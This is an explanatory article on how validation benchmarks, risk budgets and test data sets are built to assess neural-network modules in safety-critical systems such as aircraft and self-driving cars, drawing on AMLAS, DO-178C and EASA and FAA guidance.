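# Validation Benchmarks for Learned Modules in Safety-Critical Systems

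## What a validation benchmark is and why learned modules need one

A validation benchmark is the set of measurable objectives, test data, simulations and proofs that engineers and regulators use to decide whether a learned module may go into a system that can injure or kill people. A learned module is a part of such a system that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Examples are a car's pedestrian detector and a network that advises a pilot how to steer away from another aircraft. Most learned modules are neural networks, which turn an input such as a camera image into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. A training algorithm adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, until the outputs match the labels on a large set of examples.

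Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure can harm its users, the public or the environment. The US National Academies' committee report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists flight controls, reactor shutdown systems, ventilators and train brakes among the examples. The committee treats safety as a matter of degree. It defines risk as a combination of a harm's frequency and severity, and considers a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that setting. Commercial jets, for example, had a fatality risk of only 0.11 per million flights in 2022, so a person who took one flight a day could expect to fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

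### How a wrong output becomes an accident

A learned module's wrong output causes harm only through what the rest of the system then does or fails to do. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives the example of an aircraft taxiing towards a part of the airport that is closed to it. A neural network checks each image from a forward-facing camera for No Entry signs, and ordinary software counts the detections in each run of twelve results. If there are enough, the software confirms the sign and an alert goes to the cockpit.

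A false negative occurs when the network reports no sign in an image that contains one. One false negative among the twelve need not matter, but if there are too many, no alert sounds and the crew doesn't know that one should have. This is the hazard, meaning a condition of the system that can lead to harm but has not yet done so. (Aviation engineers say "failure condition".) Whether an accident follows depends on things outside the module. Pilots look out for the signs themselves and the alert is a backup for when they are distracted, so losing it counts as only a minor failure in this design. At 30 knots the aircraft covers about 46 metres in the three seconds that Pai allows for the pilot to react, and roughly 20 more while braking. Since the design asks for detection from no more than 85 metres away, the network has little over a second to get enough images right.

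A false positive is the reverse error, in which the detector reports a sign that is not there. Here it causes a needless alert, but in a car that brakes by itself it can cause an emergency stop in front of a lorry. A designer therefore cannot fix false negatives simply by making the detector easier to trigger.

How often such errors occur depends on where the module works as well as on how good it is. A trained network that no longer learns is deterministic: the same image gives the same answer every time, right or wrong. Pai therefore locates the probability of failure in the inputs:

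$$\Pr(f(x)\neq y)=\sum_{x\in X}\mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr\nolimits_X(x)$$

Here $f$ is the network, $x$ is an input from the set $X$ of possible inputs, and $y$ is the correct answer. The term $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ equals 1 when the network gets $x$ wrong and 0 otherwise, and $\Pr_X(x)$ is the frequency with which $x$ occurs in use. If the network is moved from a dry airport to a foggy one, these frequencies change, so the failure probability changes even though the weights do not.

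Engineers write down an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which they intend the system to work. The National Academies give the example of a car that may drive itself only on freeways, by day and in good weather. Engineers must know the ODD to convert an error rate into a risk.

The developer then has to convince someone else, usually a regulator, that the system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. The developer does this with a safety case, a document that sets out a structured argument backed by evidence. Some of the evidence comes from benchmark results, and some from design decisions and safeguards outside the module, such as the pilot's own eyes in Pai's example.

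### Verification, validation and the "validation set"

Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that the requirements, and the system built to them, suit the real use. If a car's detector is required to find 99% of walking adults and does, it passes verification. If the car will also meet people in wheelchairs and no requirement covers them, validation should expose the gap.

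Software engineers have tended to focus on the first activity. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote to a software engineering conference, complains that most assurance techniques concern specifications for code and few concern a system's fitness for its purpose. Shaw adds that the confidence a system needs should rise with the consequences of failure and with the degree of automation, because automation leaves fewer people able to notice a problem and step in. Learned modules in vehicles are often highly automated, and their failures often have serious consequences.

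In machine learning, a "validation set" is data held back from training that developers use to compare versions of a model and tune its settings. Developers keep the version that scores best on that set, so its score there overstates its performance and the set cannot also serve as evidence for acceptance. A validation benchmark, despite its name, covers both verification and validation, and it needs test data that nobody has used to tune the module.

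### Why ordinary software assurance does not carry over

Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, is unusually explicit, but it sets no permitted failure rate. According to Pai, this is because software faults are development errors, which a rigorous process can find and correct. The standard requires more rigour for software whose failure would have worse effects.

Two checks in that process matter most here: traceability and structural coverage. Traceability means that a reviewer can go from each requirement to the code that implements it, and back again. Structural coverage measures how thoroughly tests derived from the requirements exercise the code's structure. If those tests don't reach some of the code, either that code does something nobody asked for, or the requirements or the tests are incomplete. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*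 (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) explains why both checks are hard to apply to learned modules.

Engineers cannot usefully trace a neural network's behaviour to particular lines of code or weights. The code multiplies and adds, and could be the same in a detector of airport signs and a detector of tumours. The detectors differ in their weights, but no engineer can identify which weights implement "find a No Entry sign in the rain". According to the National Academies, the closest thing to a specification is the set of training examples, which can never include every input. Training can also produce rules that nobody wanted. For example, one system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background.

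Structural coverage is far too easy to achieve on a neural network. In hand-written code, a rule might trigger braking if there is an obstacle ahead and the speed is above 10 km/h. The strictest measure in DO-178C, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests in which each condition by itself changes the outcome. Three tests are enough for this rule: obstacle and fast, obstacle and slow, no obstacle and fast. Omitting any of them leaves part of the logic unchecked. A typical network has hardly any such logic in its code, and every input passes through every line.

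In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) measured how much code test inputs executed in 15 networks, for tasks from reading digits to steering a car. Ten randomly chosen inputs executed all the code in every network, and for most networks a single input was enough. The researchers also found thousands of wrong behaviours in those networks. One steering network turned correctly for a road image but turned the other way, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker copy.

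MC/DC is no better, for reasons that depend on the activation function, the formula that each unit (neuron) of the network applies to its result. If the function is smooth, the code has no branches, and *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017) concludes that one test satisfies MC/DC. The common ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, which puts an if-then-else in each neuron. The number of branch combinations then grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and the paper classes MC/DC as intractable.

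Researchers have tried to improve on code coverage by counting neurons instead of lines. Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test. It looked more discriminating at first, because the ten inputs that covered all the code activated at most 34% of the neurons, and at most 1.5% in networks trained on large photographs. But *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) describes a later experiment in which 25 random images of handwritten digits brought neuron coverage close to 100%. In the tests by Pei and colleagues, 10,000 such images had reached only 58% to 84%, depending on the network. Neuron coverage varies too much with the network and the threshold to be a good acceptance criterion.

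Higher coverage does not seem to go with finding more faults either. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) compared a coverage measure modelled on MC/DC with the share of adversarial images (images altered to fool the network) in 200 test sets of 1,000 images each. The correlation was −0.54, so sets with more adversarial images tended to have lower coverage. This was a small experiment on one network, but it agreed with the main study's results for five other structural measures.

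Aircraft can still use some learned modules. DO-178C grades software from Level A, where failure is catastrophic, to Level E, where it has no effect on safety. Dmitriev and colleagues show that a network can meet every objective at Level D, partly because the objectives that cause networks trouble do not apply there. Regulators have set similar limits. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the European regulator will at first refuse learned modules at Levels A and B, and that an early trial with the US regulator involved a Level D network that only suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. EUROCAE, a European standards body, is preparing a dedicated standard, ED-324, with the American SAE, and lists the supporting information for it as a draft due on 30 June 2027.

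For the more dangerous uses, only evidence about behaviour remains. Pai expects regulators to give learned components a numerical failure target as well as a level of process rigour, which would differ from how they treat ordinary software. Mathematical proof can supply some of the evidence for small networks, but the National Academies judge that the methods do not scale to large ones, so most of the evidence must come from testing.

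### How it differs from a research leaderboard

Machine-learning research has its own benchmarks, which people confuse with validation benchmarks. The best known is ImageNet, a collection of photographs, each labelled with an object such as "airplane". In 2012, a network called AlexNet classified these photographs far more accurately than any earlier method, which led computer vision researchers to adopt deep neural networks.

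ImageNet had no pass mark, and a score was good if it beat the previous one. A validation benchmark needs a pass mark set in advance, so a module can outperform every other and still fail. The pass mark has to be derived from the risk that society will tolerate, and the National Academies want engineers, companies, regulators and the public to help decide what that risk is.

ImageNet accuracy also counts all wrong labels equally, regardless of which classes the network confused. In a car, mistaking a pedestrian for a shadow is usually more dangerous than the reverse. Ordinary training makes this worse because it minimises the average error, so it tends to favour accuracy in common situations over accuracy in rare ones, including some that are dangerous.

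An image-classification leaderboard also does not state an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which a module is meant to operate. Its test pictures come from the same collection as its training pictures, so relying on a good score means assuming that the module will be used under the conditions it was trained in. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) point out in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey of safety methods for neural networks, that real applications often violate this assumption. Weather changes, car makers mount cameras differently, and hospitals use different imaging protocols.

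A research group that places low on a leaderboard loses some prestige, whereas a module that misses a target objective on a validation benchmark should stay out of service until someone has changed the module, its safeguards or its ODD. A leaderboard also need not withdraw a score known to be wrong. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (2026) audits a leaderboard that ranks robot-control models on safety in simulation. A defect in the scoring code raised a robot's risk score when it succeeded at its task, which could steer users towards less capable models. A revision removed the defect, but 26 of the 30 entries had not been re-scored at the time of the audit.

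### The shortage of suitable data

Anyone building a validation benchmark has little existing material to draw on. The National Academies found that few public data sets exist for safety-critical uses, and those cover very few applications. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a similar gap for detectors that should flag inputs unlike the training data. Image analysis has some shared methods and data sets, but other fields still need them. A detector's results also depend heavily on which unfamiliar samples the tester chooses.

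The committee proposes that each new data set should divide the task into scenarios and quantify how severe the harm could be in each. Developers would then have to bring the risk, which is harm multiplied by probability, below a set tolerance for a range of assumptions about how often each scenario occurs.

This is a tougher demand than high accuracy, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a detector errs in 1% of routine scenes, where each error does 1 unit of harm, and in 2% of scenes with children at dusk, where each error does 100 units. If these dusk scenes make up 1% of driving, overall accuracy is 98.99% and the average harm per scene is about 0.03 units. If they make up 10%, accuracy falls only to 98.9%, but the average harm rises sevenfold, to about 0.21 units.

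The proposal does not settle the severity figures or the plausible range of frequencies, and two competent teams could easily disagree about both. Publishing the data also creates a problem, because developers can train on anything they can download. The National Academies committee wants public data sets to advance research, but for the acceptance decision it asks for a separate verification and validation team that specifies and collects its own data.

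## From mission goals and hazards to measurable objectives

Before a team collects test data, it has to set target objectives for the module. A target objective is a measurable condition with a threshold that a reviewer can trace back to one of the system's goals or hazards. A widely used method for writing these objectives is the University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). It divides the assurance of a learned module into six stages, from scoping to deployment, and each stage adds to the safety case. The first two stages produce the objectives.

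### From a goal to the module's share

The mission goal of a self-driving car in a town is to get passengers to their destinations in reasonable time. In hazard analysis, safety engineers list what could go wrong on the way, such as the car approaching an occupied pedestrian crossing without slowing down. They rate how bad the result could be and how often the situation arises. Then they write a system safety requirement, for example that the car must stop before any crossing with a person on it. This requirement applies to the whole car, including its brakes and tyres.

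AMLAS starts only at this point. Hawkins and colleagues expect domain experts or regulators to supply the system safety requirements and the acceptable level of risk, and the AMLAS argument explicitly assumes that both are correct. A team can therefore follow the method without error and still miss a hazard that nobody identified beforehand.

Next the engineers divide the requirement among the car's parts. In the AMLAS example, when the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the object detector must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. The wording deliberately leaves out neural networks and metrics, so it could also apply to a laser scanner with hand-written software. The distance must be long enough for the rest of the car to respond. At 50 km/h a car that brakes firmly needs about 14 metres to stop, so 50 metres leaves roughly two and a half seconds to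 detect the person, confirm the detection and apply the brakes.

### Making the requirement measurable

No test program can score "identify" or "correct position", so the second stage of AMLAS translates them. The example objectives include these:

- The module finds the position of the specified feature in each image to within 5 pixels.
- It identifies any person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93.
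- Each bounding box, the rectangle that the detector draws around a person, is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would hold the whole person.
- It performs as required in all the lighting the car will meet, and whatever the person's pose.

The first three concern performance and the last concerns robustness, the ability to cope with inputs that differ somewhat from the training data. AMLAS requires both kinds of objective.

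Hawkins and colleagues offer these as illustrations, and they would need more work before a tester could base a decision on them. A detector that draws no boxes satisfies the box rule. "Accuracy" is also ambiguous. If the tester measures it per image, and one image in a hundred contains a person, a detector that never reports a person scores 0.99. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure.

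Even the 5-pixel rule depends on how the car uses the module's output. Suppose the camera sits 1.5 metres above a flat road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and the car estimates distance from the point where a person's feet meet the road. A 5-pixel sideways error then shifts the estimated position of a pedestrian 50 metres away by only 25 centimetres, but a vertical error of the same size changes the estimated distance to 60 or 43 metres.

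AMLAS has a step for catching this kind of mistake, in which domain experts review the objectives or engineers simulate a system that meets them. For example, an engineer could take a perfect simulated detector and degrade its output until it only just meets every objective. If the simulated car still hits someone, the objectives are wrong, even if the real module later scores well on them. Developers also report any new way they find for the module to fail to the system's safety engineers, who may have to rate the hazard again. SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian emergency-braking system, follows AMLAS through all of these steps.

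### Where a threshold comes from

The AMLAS example gives no reason for requiring an accuracy of 0.93 rather than 0.99. Hawkins and colleagues name three sources of criteria for acceptable risk: an existing system, an existing standard, and the judgement of people who know the setting well. In practice, human performance often serves as the existing system, and the required accuracy can be calculated from a risk budget.

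The easiest reference is an existing system, where there is one. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) states that a learned module should bring no more risk than an equivalent traditional system. This approach works well for systems like Collins Aerospace's cruising-altitude adviser, in which a small network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, because engineers can compare the two. A driverless taxi's only predecessor is the human driver.

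For cancer screening, Hawkins and colleagues suggest setting true and false positive rates based partly on how well human experts perform and how much checking follows. Human performance is a less clear standard for driving. The average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a manufacturer and its critics can choose very different humans to compare with. Matching the average can also conceal a change in who gets hurt. A car that hits fewer adults but more children than human drivers do might still match their overall average.

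One advantage of standards is that the applicant cannot negotiate them. Aviation rules require more severe failures to be rarer, and the guidance for large aeroplanes limits catastrophic failure conditions to around one per billion flight hours or fewer. That limit applies to aircraft failures per hour, while a network's errors are counted per image, so someone still has to convert between the two rates.

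### A worked risk budget

The calculation starts with a tolerable accident rate and divides it up. All values in this table are invented to illustrate the calculation for the detector at the crossing.

| Assumption | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable rate of collisions with pedestrians at crossings | $R$ | 1 per 100 million km |
| Share of that risk allotted to missed detections | $s$ | 10% |
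| Encounters in which the car must brake for someone on a crossing | $k$ | 1 per 10 km |
| Chance that the car hits a missed pedestrian if no backup acts | $h$ | 10% |
| Chance that the backup brake fails too, given a miss | $b$ | 1% |

The permitted miss rate per encounter is then

$$m=\frac{R\,s}{k\,h\,b}=\frac{10^{-8}\times 0.1}{0.1\times 0.1\times 0.01}=10^{-5}$$

The detector may therefore miss at most one pedestrian in 100,000 encounters. This rate is hard to demonstrate because such rare misses take a very large number of trials to count.

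An error in any input changes the permitted miss rate by the same factor. If missed pedestrians jump clear half as often as the engineers believed, the chance $h$ rises and the permitted miss rate falls in proportion. The 10% share is chosen rather than measured, because the other 90% has to cover brakes, tyres, other software, people who step out too late for any car to stop, and hazards that nobody thought of. The number of encounters depends on the ODD. If the same car moves to a district with ten times as many pedestrians on its crossings, its detector's permitted miss rate falls to a tenth of what it was.

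The per-encounter target must then be converted into a per-image target, which depends heavily on how correlated the detector's errors are across images. Suppose the detector gets ten images of each pedestrian in time to brake, and one detection is enough. If errors in different images were independent, the detector could miss the person in 32% of images and still meet the target, because $0.32^{10}$ is about $10^{-5}$. If instead anything that causes a miss in one image, such as a dark coat, causes a miss in all ten, the detector can miss the person in only one image in 100,000. If the AMLAS figure of 0.93 means that the detector misses 7% of images with a person in them, it meets the target by a huge margin when errors are independent, but misses 7,000 times too many pedestrians when they are fully correlated. Real detectors lie somewhere in between, so a team should either set and measure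 the objective per encounter or measure how strongly the errors are correlated.

### What a backup or a human overseer changes

AMLAS requires engineers to consider the rest of the system when they allocate a requirement, and a backup that uses no machine learning can make the module's requirement less strict. In the example above, the backup brake raises the detector's allowable miss rate by a factor of 100. Without it, the detector would be allowed to miss no more than one pedestrian in 10 million.

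Engineers can easily overstate the backup's reliability, because the 1% in the table is the chance that it fails *when the detector has already missed*, not its overall failure rate. Suppose the backup is a radar that misses 1% of pedestrians overall, but 20% on wet evenings, when the camera also does badly. If most of the camera's misses happen on such evenings, its permitted miss rate falls from one in 100,000 to about one in 2 million.

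In conventional aircraft systems, designers can sometimes assign an item a lower assurance level, meaning less development rigour, because the architecture contains independent alternatives. EASA does not want this for items inside a learned constituent, its term for a module together with the processing around it. Separate constituents in one system may still receive different levels.

The European space sector relies more heavily on architecture. The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from ECSS, which writes common standards for European space projects, gives guidance on putting learned functions inside a "safety cage", in which parallel processes guard against catastrophic states. The guidance does not cover Category A software, the most critical class.

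A human overseer has the same place in the formula as the radar, but the value is much harder to estimate. Hawkins and colleagues mention automation bias, people's tendency to accept what an automated system tells them. EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that users may trust a system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Suppose a safety driver is the only backup and catches 90% of the detector's misses in a short trial. The permitted miss rate is then one in a million. If months without incident reduce the catch rate to 50%, the permitted miss rate falls to one in five million. A better detector may lower the catch rate further, since it gives its overseer less practice.

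### When safety and the mission pull apart

A car that never moves would hit nobody but would be useless, so Hawkins and colleagues want objectives that reduce the sources of harm while keeping performance acceptable. For the crossing, this means limiting both missed pedestrians and needless emergency stops.

Suppose the operator will accept one needless stop per 50,000 km. At an average of 50 km/h, this distance takes 1,000 hours, during which a camera taking ten images a second takes 36 million. If the car brakes on a single detection, the detector may falsely detect a pedestrian in no more than one of these images. The car could avoid this strict requirement by braking only if at least five images in a batch of ten show a pedestrian. If errors are independent, the detector could then be wrong in this way in about 1.6% of images and still meet the operator's limit.

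The trade-off is that the five-in-ten rule misses more pedestrians. If errors are again assumed to be independent, a detector that misses 7% of images would overlook a real pedestrian in about three encounters in a trillion under the single-detection rule. Under the five-in-ten rule, it would overlook about 1.9 in 100,000, nearly twice the risk budget. Real errors are not independent (the same statue appears in all ten images), so the exact numbers mean little, but the direction of the trade-off is the same.

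An objective should therefore record the limits on missed pedestrians and needless stops together, along with the confirmation rule, the operational design domain (ODD), the hazard or goal behind each limit, and who accepted the trade-off. Otherwise, an engineer responding to complaints about needless stops can make the detector less sensitive and improve one score without noticing that the change has used up the allowance for missed pedestrians.

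Some systems cannot stop when a module's output is uncertain, such as a spacecraft in its final descent whose camera software cannot reliably identify the ground below. A missing output can then be as dangerous as a wrong one, so availability becomes a safety requirement with its own threshold.

### What authorities ask for

EASA's concept paper follows a process similar to that of AMLAS. It covers two levels of application, those that assist a person and those in which a person and the system work as a team. The applicant describes the module's inputs and outputs, lists its failure modes, chooses metrics with preliminary thresholds, and uses those metrics to estimate the probability of each failure. Where the safety assessment is quantitative, EASA wants these estimates to be conservative.

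One part of this has no counterpart in conventional software. A network usually does worse on new data than on the data used to develop it, and the difference is the generalisation gap. EASA suggests estimating the error in use as

$$E_{\text{out}}\approx E_{\text{in}}+\text{generalisation gap}$$

where $E_{\text{in}}$ is the error on the development data. If a detector misses 1% there and analysis puts the gap at up to half a percentage point, the safety assessment should work with 1.5%. EASA cautions that these are averages, so a low figure can conceal a cluster of failures in one kind of scene. It also acknowledges that connecting probabilities in machine learning with those in safety analysis is difficult and needs more research.

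EASA combines this calculation with what it calls learning assurance, which consists of planned steps to find and correct errors in the learning process. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise its main objectives. Applicants must choose suitable metrics, test on independent data that reflect operating conditions, and quantify how well the module generalises. They must check that the data are complete, accurate and correctly labelled, and record how they produced each version of the model. If they convert the trained network to run on an aircraft's computer, they must show that the conversion has not degraded its behaviour.

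The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has concentrated on the trained network itself. In meetings with industry, it described six engineering characteristics, which Bezzecchi and colleagues list. The right-hand column applies them to Pai's example, a detector of No Entry signs.

| Characteristic | Meaning | A possible question for the sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data | In what share of labelled images is the answer right? |
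| Behaviour | What the model does inside its ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | What does it report in fog, if the ODD excludes fog? |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error when the model makes predictions | How many signs will it miss per thousand images in use? |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is | How sure can the applicant be of that miss rate? |
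| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes | How much darker can an image get before the answer flips? |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Do the images include every distance up to 85 metres? |

The FAA expects applicants to turn these characteristics into requirements for their own system and to show that the deployed system meets them. The FAA does not set the thresholds, so applicants have to derive them.

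In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles. It builds on two older standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault because the design is inadequate for the situation. A detector's failure to notice a person in a dark coat is usually a hazard of the second type. Under ISO/PAS 8800, manufacturers should derive the learned module's safety requirements from the vehicle's, manage data sets through a defined life cycle, and support the result with an assurance argument. Manufacturers set the numerical thresholds themselves.

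Space projects have fewer standards to follow. ECSS acknowledges that its software quality requirements suit deterministic control algorithms but not learning systems, and that space agencies still leave each project to define its own standards. The handbook offers non-binding guidance to fill the gap.

### Aviation rules still in draft

The joint aviation standard from EUROCAE and SAE, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the drafting committee's slides for an August 2025 meeting with the FAA, reports about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot and gives a target publication date of June 2026. As of early December 2026, EUROCAE still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

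The first issue will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and in aircraft it will go no higher than Level C. An applicant must still carry out the usual hazard assessment first, and cannot use the standard if it results in Level A or B. Pai's sign detector would qualify because losing its alert is a minor failure, but a network whose failure could bring down an aircraft would not. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not yet agreed on guidance for Levels A and B. The committee plans a second issue that covers more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

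EASA's own rules are not final either. It put its first proposal, a general set of specifications for trustworthy AI, out for comment from 10 November 2025 to 10 March 2026. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. The technical guidance is advancing faster than the rules. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper that adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the human may be remote or absent.

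### Judging the process or the finished module

Part of the difficulty over ED-324 is a disagreement about what an authority should examine. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA worries the draft emphasizes development processes over evaluation of the module that flies.

The argument for relying on process evidence comes from conventional aviation software, where authorities accept that rigorous development leaves few enough errors. In its slides, the committee defends the same approach for learned modules, arguing that objectives become stricter as the effects of failure get worse, a systematic process limits development errors and unintended behaviour, and existing standards for the rest of the aircraft stay unchanged. Process evidence can also expose problems that are not visible in a test score. If the same photographs appear in both the training and the test data, for instance,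 the score looks excellent, and only the team's data-handling records will show why it is unreliable.

The FAA's concern is reasonable because the old argument depended on traceability, which neural networks lack. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights can produce networks that fail on different images, so a team could complete every process objective and still end up with the worse network.

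The two positions are more similar than they sound. The committee also describes its approach as performance-based, and equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds. The FAA accepted descriptions of training data and procedure from Collins Aerospace along with test results. The slides' claim that a deployed model is software, and therefore either correct or incorrect, is less convincing. A detector that misses one sign in a thousand is "correct" only if the threshold allows that miss rate, and somebody has to justify the threshold.

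A validation benchmark should pass or fail a module on its measured behaviour, and should require process evidence that the measurement can be trusted. A module that misses its threshold should fail however good its paperwork is, and meeting the threshold should not be enough if nobody can show where the test data came from.

Some researchers doubt that existing standards and certification processes can be adapted enough to cover AI. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA prefers to work within current aviation processes and add new methods only where the existing ones clearly fall short. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US research report, instead recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

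### "What is a pedestrian?"

All of this assumes that somebody can write down what the module should do, which is doubtful for perception. A person pushing a bicycle is presumably a pedestrian, but it is less clear how to classify a child on a scooter, a worker halfway out of a manhole or a life-sized figure on a poster. Engineers use learning for this task because nobody has managed to write the rule. Critics conclude that there is no specification to verify against, and that a score of 0.93 measures agreement with whoever labelled the images.

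Hawkins and colleagues concede much of this. They describe a "semantic gap" between what people implicitly want from the module and the explicit requirements that developers work with. They consider it very hard to formalise even a credible set of concrete requirements for an open environment such as a street, let alone a complete set. EASA likewise told the Asian and Pacific authorities that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data.

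The objection does not apply to every learned module. The cruising-altitude network replaces an algorithm, so engineers can calculate the correct output. The objection is also weaker than it seems for pedestrian detection, because definitions matter only where they change what the car does. If the car must brake for people on foot and people on scooters alike, it doesn't need to tell them apart, and the requirement can cover any person in the car's path. The poster is a harder case, because a definition broad enough to include it will cause needless stops.

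Labelling instructions can serve as part of a specification. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a requirement to locate pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position. A person fills many pixels, so labellers need a rule for which point counts as the position. The paper's rule is to mark the part of the body closest to the roadway, which is sensible for safety because a car would reach that part first.

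Labels are human judgements, and people disagree. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical study in which three retinal specialists labelled the same images in two ways, first by majority vote and then by discussing their differences until they agreed. The same model's error rate was 30% lower, in relative terms, when scored against the second set of labels. If the labelling procedure can change an error rate by that much, a threshold means little unless the objective also states how to label the data.

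Rare events remain the most serious problem because they have the least data. Hawkins and colleagues reply that developers still need concrete safety requirements for those events, which seems right but incomplete. A team can write a precise objective for wheelchairs, and another for people lying in the road, without defining "pedestrian", but it cannot know that its list is complete. It can reserve part of the risk budget for unlisted cases, although the size of that reserve will be largely a guess.

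## What a test data set must cover and how it is kept independent

Once a team has set its objectives, it needs test data that can show whether the module meets them. The operational design domain (ODD) largely determines what the data should contain. The team lists the conditions that vary within the ODD, sets a range for each, chooses which combinations to test, and sets a minimum number of cases for each slice. A slice is a subset of cases, such as children at dusk, that the team scores separately.

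### From operating conditions to a test plan

Some conditions, such as rainfall, have infinitely many values, so testers divide them into bands. Hawkins and colleagues want the team to justify the bands. This matters because if "night" includes both lit and unlit streets, good results on the lit streets can hide bad results on the unlit ones.

Suppose the team testing the detector at the pedestrian crossing lists four conditions with three values each. The full grid has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. A pairwise design needs only these nine:

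| Test | Light | Weather | Person | Part of body hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | Adult | None |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Child | One third |
| 3 | Day | Fog | Wheelchair user | Two thirds |
| 4 | Dusk | Clear | Child | Two thirds |
| 5 | Dusk | Rain | Wheelchair user | None |
| 6 | Dusk | Fog | Adult | One third |
| 7 | Night | Clear | Wheelchair user | One third |
| 8 | Night | Rain | Adult | Two thirds |
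| 9 | Night | Fog | Child | None |

Pick any two columns, and every combination of their values appears exactly once. If the team wants at least 300 separate encounters per test, the full grid takes 24,300 encounters and the pairwise design 2,700. (With 300, a detector that misses 1% of pedestrians has only about a 5% chance of getting through without a miss, provided its misses are independent.)

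Nine tests are enough only if failures rarely require more than two conditions to coincide, which is doubtful for a neural network. The table has no test with a child on a rainy night, and it includes only 36 of the 108 possible three-way combinations. A design with 27 tests can include all 108 and seems the better choice here, though it requires 8,100 encounters.

A pairwise design reduces the number of tests more when the variables have more values. Hawkins and colleagues describe a road-sign classifier with 43 types of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of occlusion, which makes 16,856 combinations. A pairwise design needs at least 344 tests, because each of the 43 signs has to appear at each of the eight degrees of occlusion.

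Software can measure how much of such a plan an existing data set covers. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) use k-projection coverage, which checks the labels on each image to see which combinations of conditions are present. The method can also identify the additions that would raise coverage most. These can include unlikely scenes, such as a sunny one with snow and a rainbow, so Sahu and Carlan filter them by how likely each is in real life and how hard it would be to obtain.

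Filtering by likelihood can remove rare cases that are still within the ODD, so a team should remove impossible combinations but be much more reluctant to remove unlikely ones. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car with its high beams on in fog, on a rainy day with ice on the road, while another vehicle approaches on the wrong side. Hardly any ordinary data set will contain this combination, but it is within the ODD, and they think a good independent test set might include it.

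Finding the remaining cases costs money. The review *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) treats data collection as a sequence of decisions about where to drive next to fill the gaps in joint coverage in as few kilometres as possible.

### Relevant, complete, balanced and accurate

Hawkins and colleagues set out four properties that the data should have, often called desiderata:

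- **Relevant** data match the intended use. Images for a car's detector should come from a camera mounted roughly where the car's own camera will be, which rules out aerial views.
- **Complete** data cover the conditions on the list. For a car that drives at all hours, these include sunlight, cloud, street lighting and country roads lit only by headlights.
- **Balanced** data have enough cases of each class and each important feature. A model for detecting acute kidney failure reported excellent accuracy, but 93.6% of the patients in its training data were male.
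- **Accurate** data have correct labels.

Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems will never have complete data. They ask the team to identify the combinations that have no data and explain why each gap is tolerable.

Balance can conflict with the operational profile, the frequency with which each kind of situation occurs in real use. A test set that follows the profile contains few children at night, so it says little about them. A balanced set contains plenty, but its average score no longer describes real driving. In this invented example, a balanced set has 1,000 encounters in each of four slices:

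| Slice | Misses per 1,000 | Miss rate | Share of real encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults by day | 2 | 0.2% | 70% |
| Adults at night | 20 | 2% | 20% |
| Children by day | 5 | 0.5% | 9% |
| Children at night | 80 | 8% | 1% |

The detector misses 107 of 4,000 pedestrians, a headline rate of 2.7%. To estimate the rate in real use, the team weights each slice's miss rate $m_i$ by its real share $w_i$:

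$$m=\sum_i w_i m_i=0.14\%+0.40\%+0.045\%+0.08\%\approx 0.67\%$$

Weighting makes the same detector look four times better. The weighted rate is the right one to compare with a risk budget, but it should never replace the slice scores. Children at night account for 1% of encounters but 12% of misses, and an 8% miss rate for them may be unacceptable however rare those encounters are.

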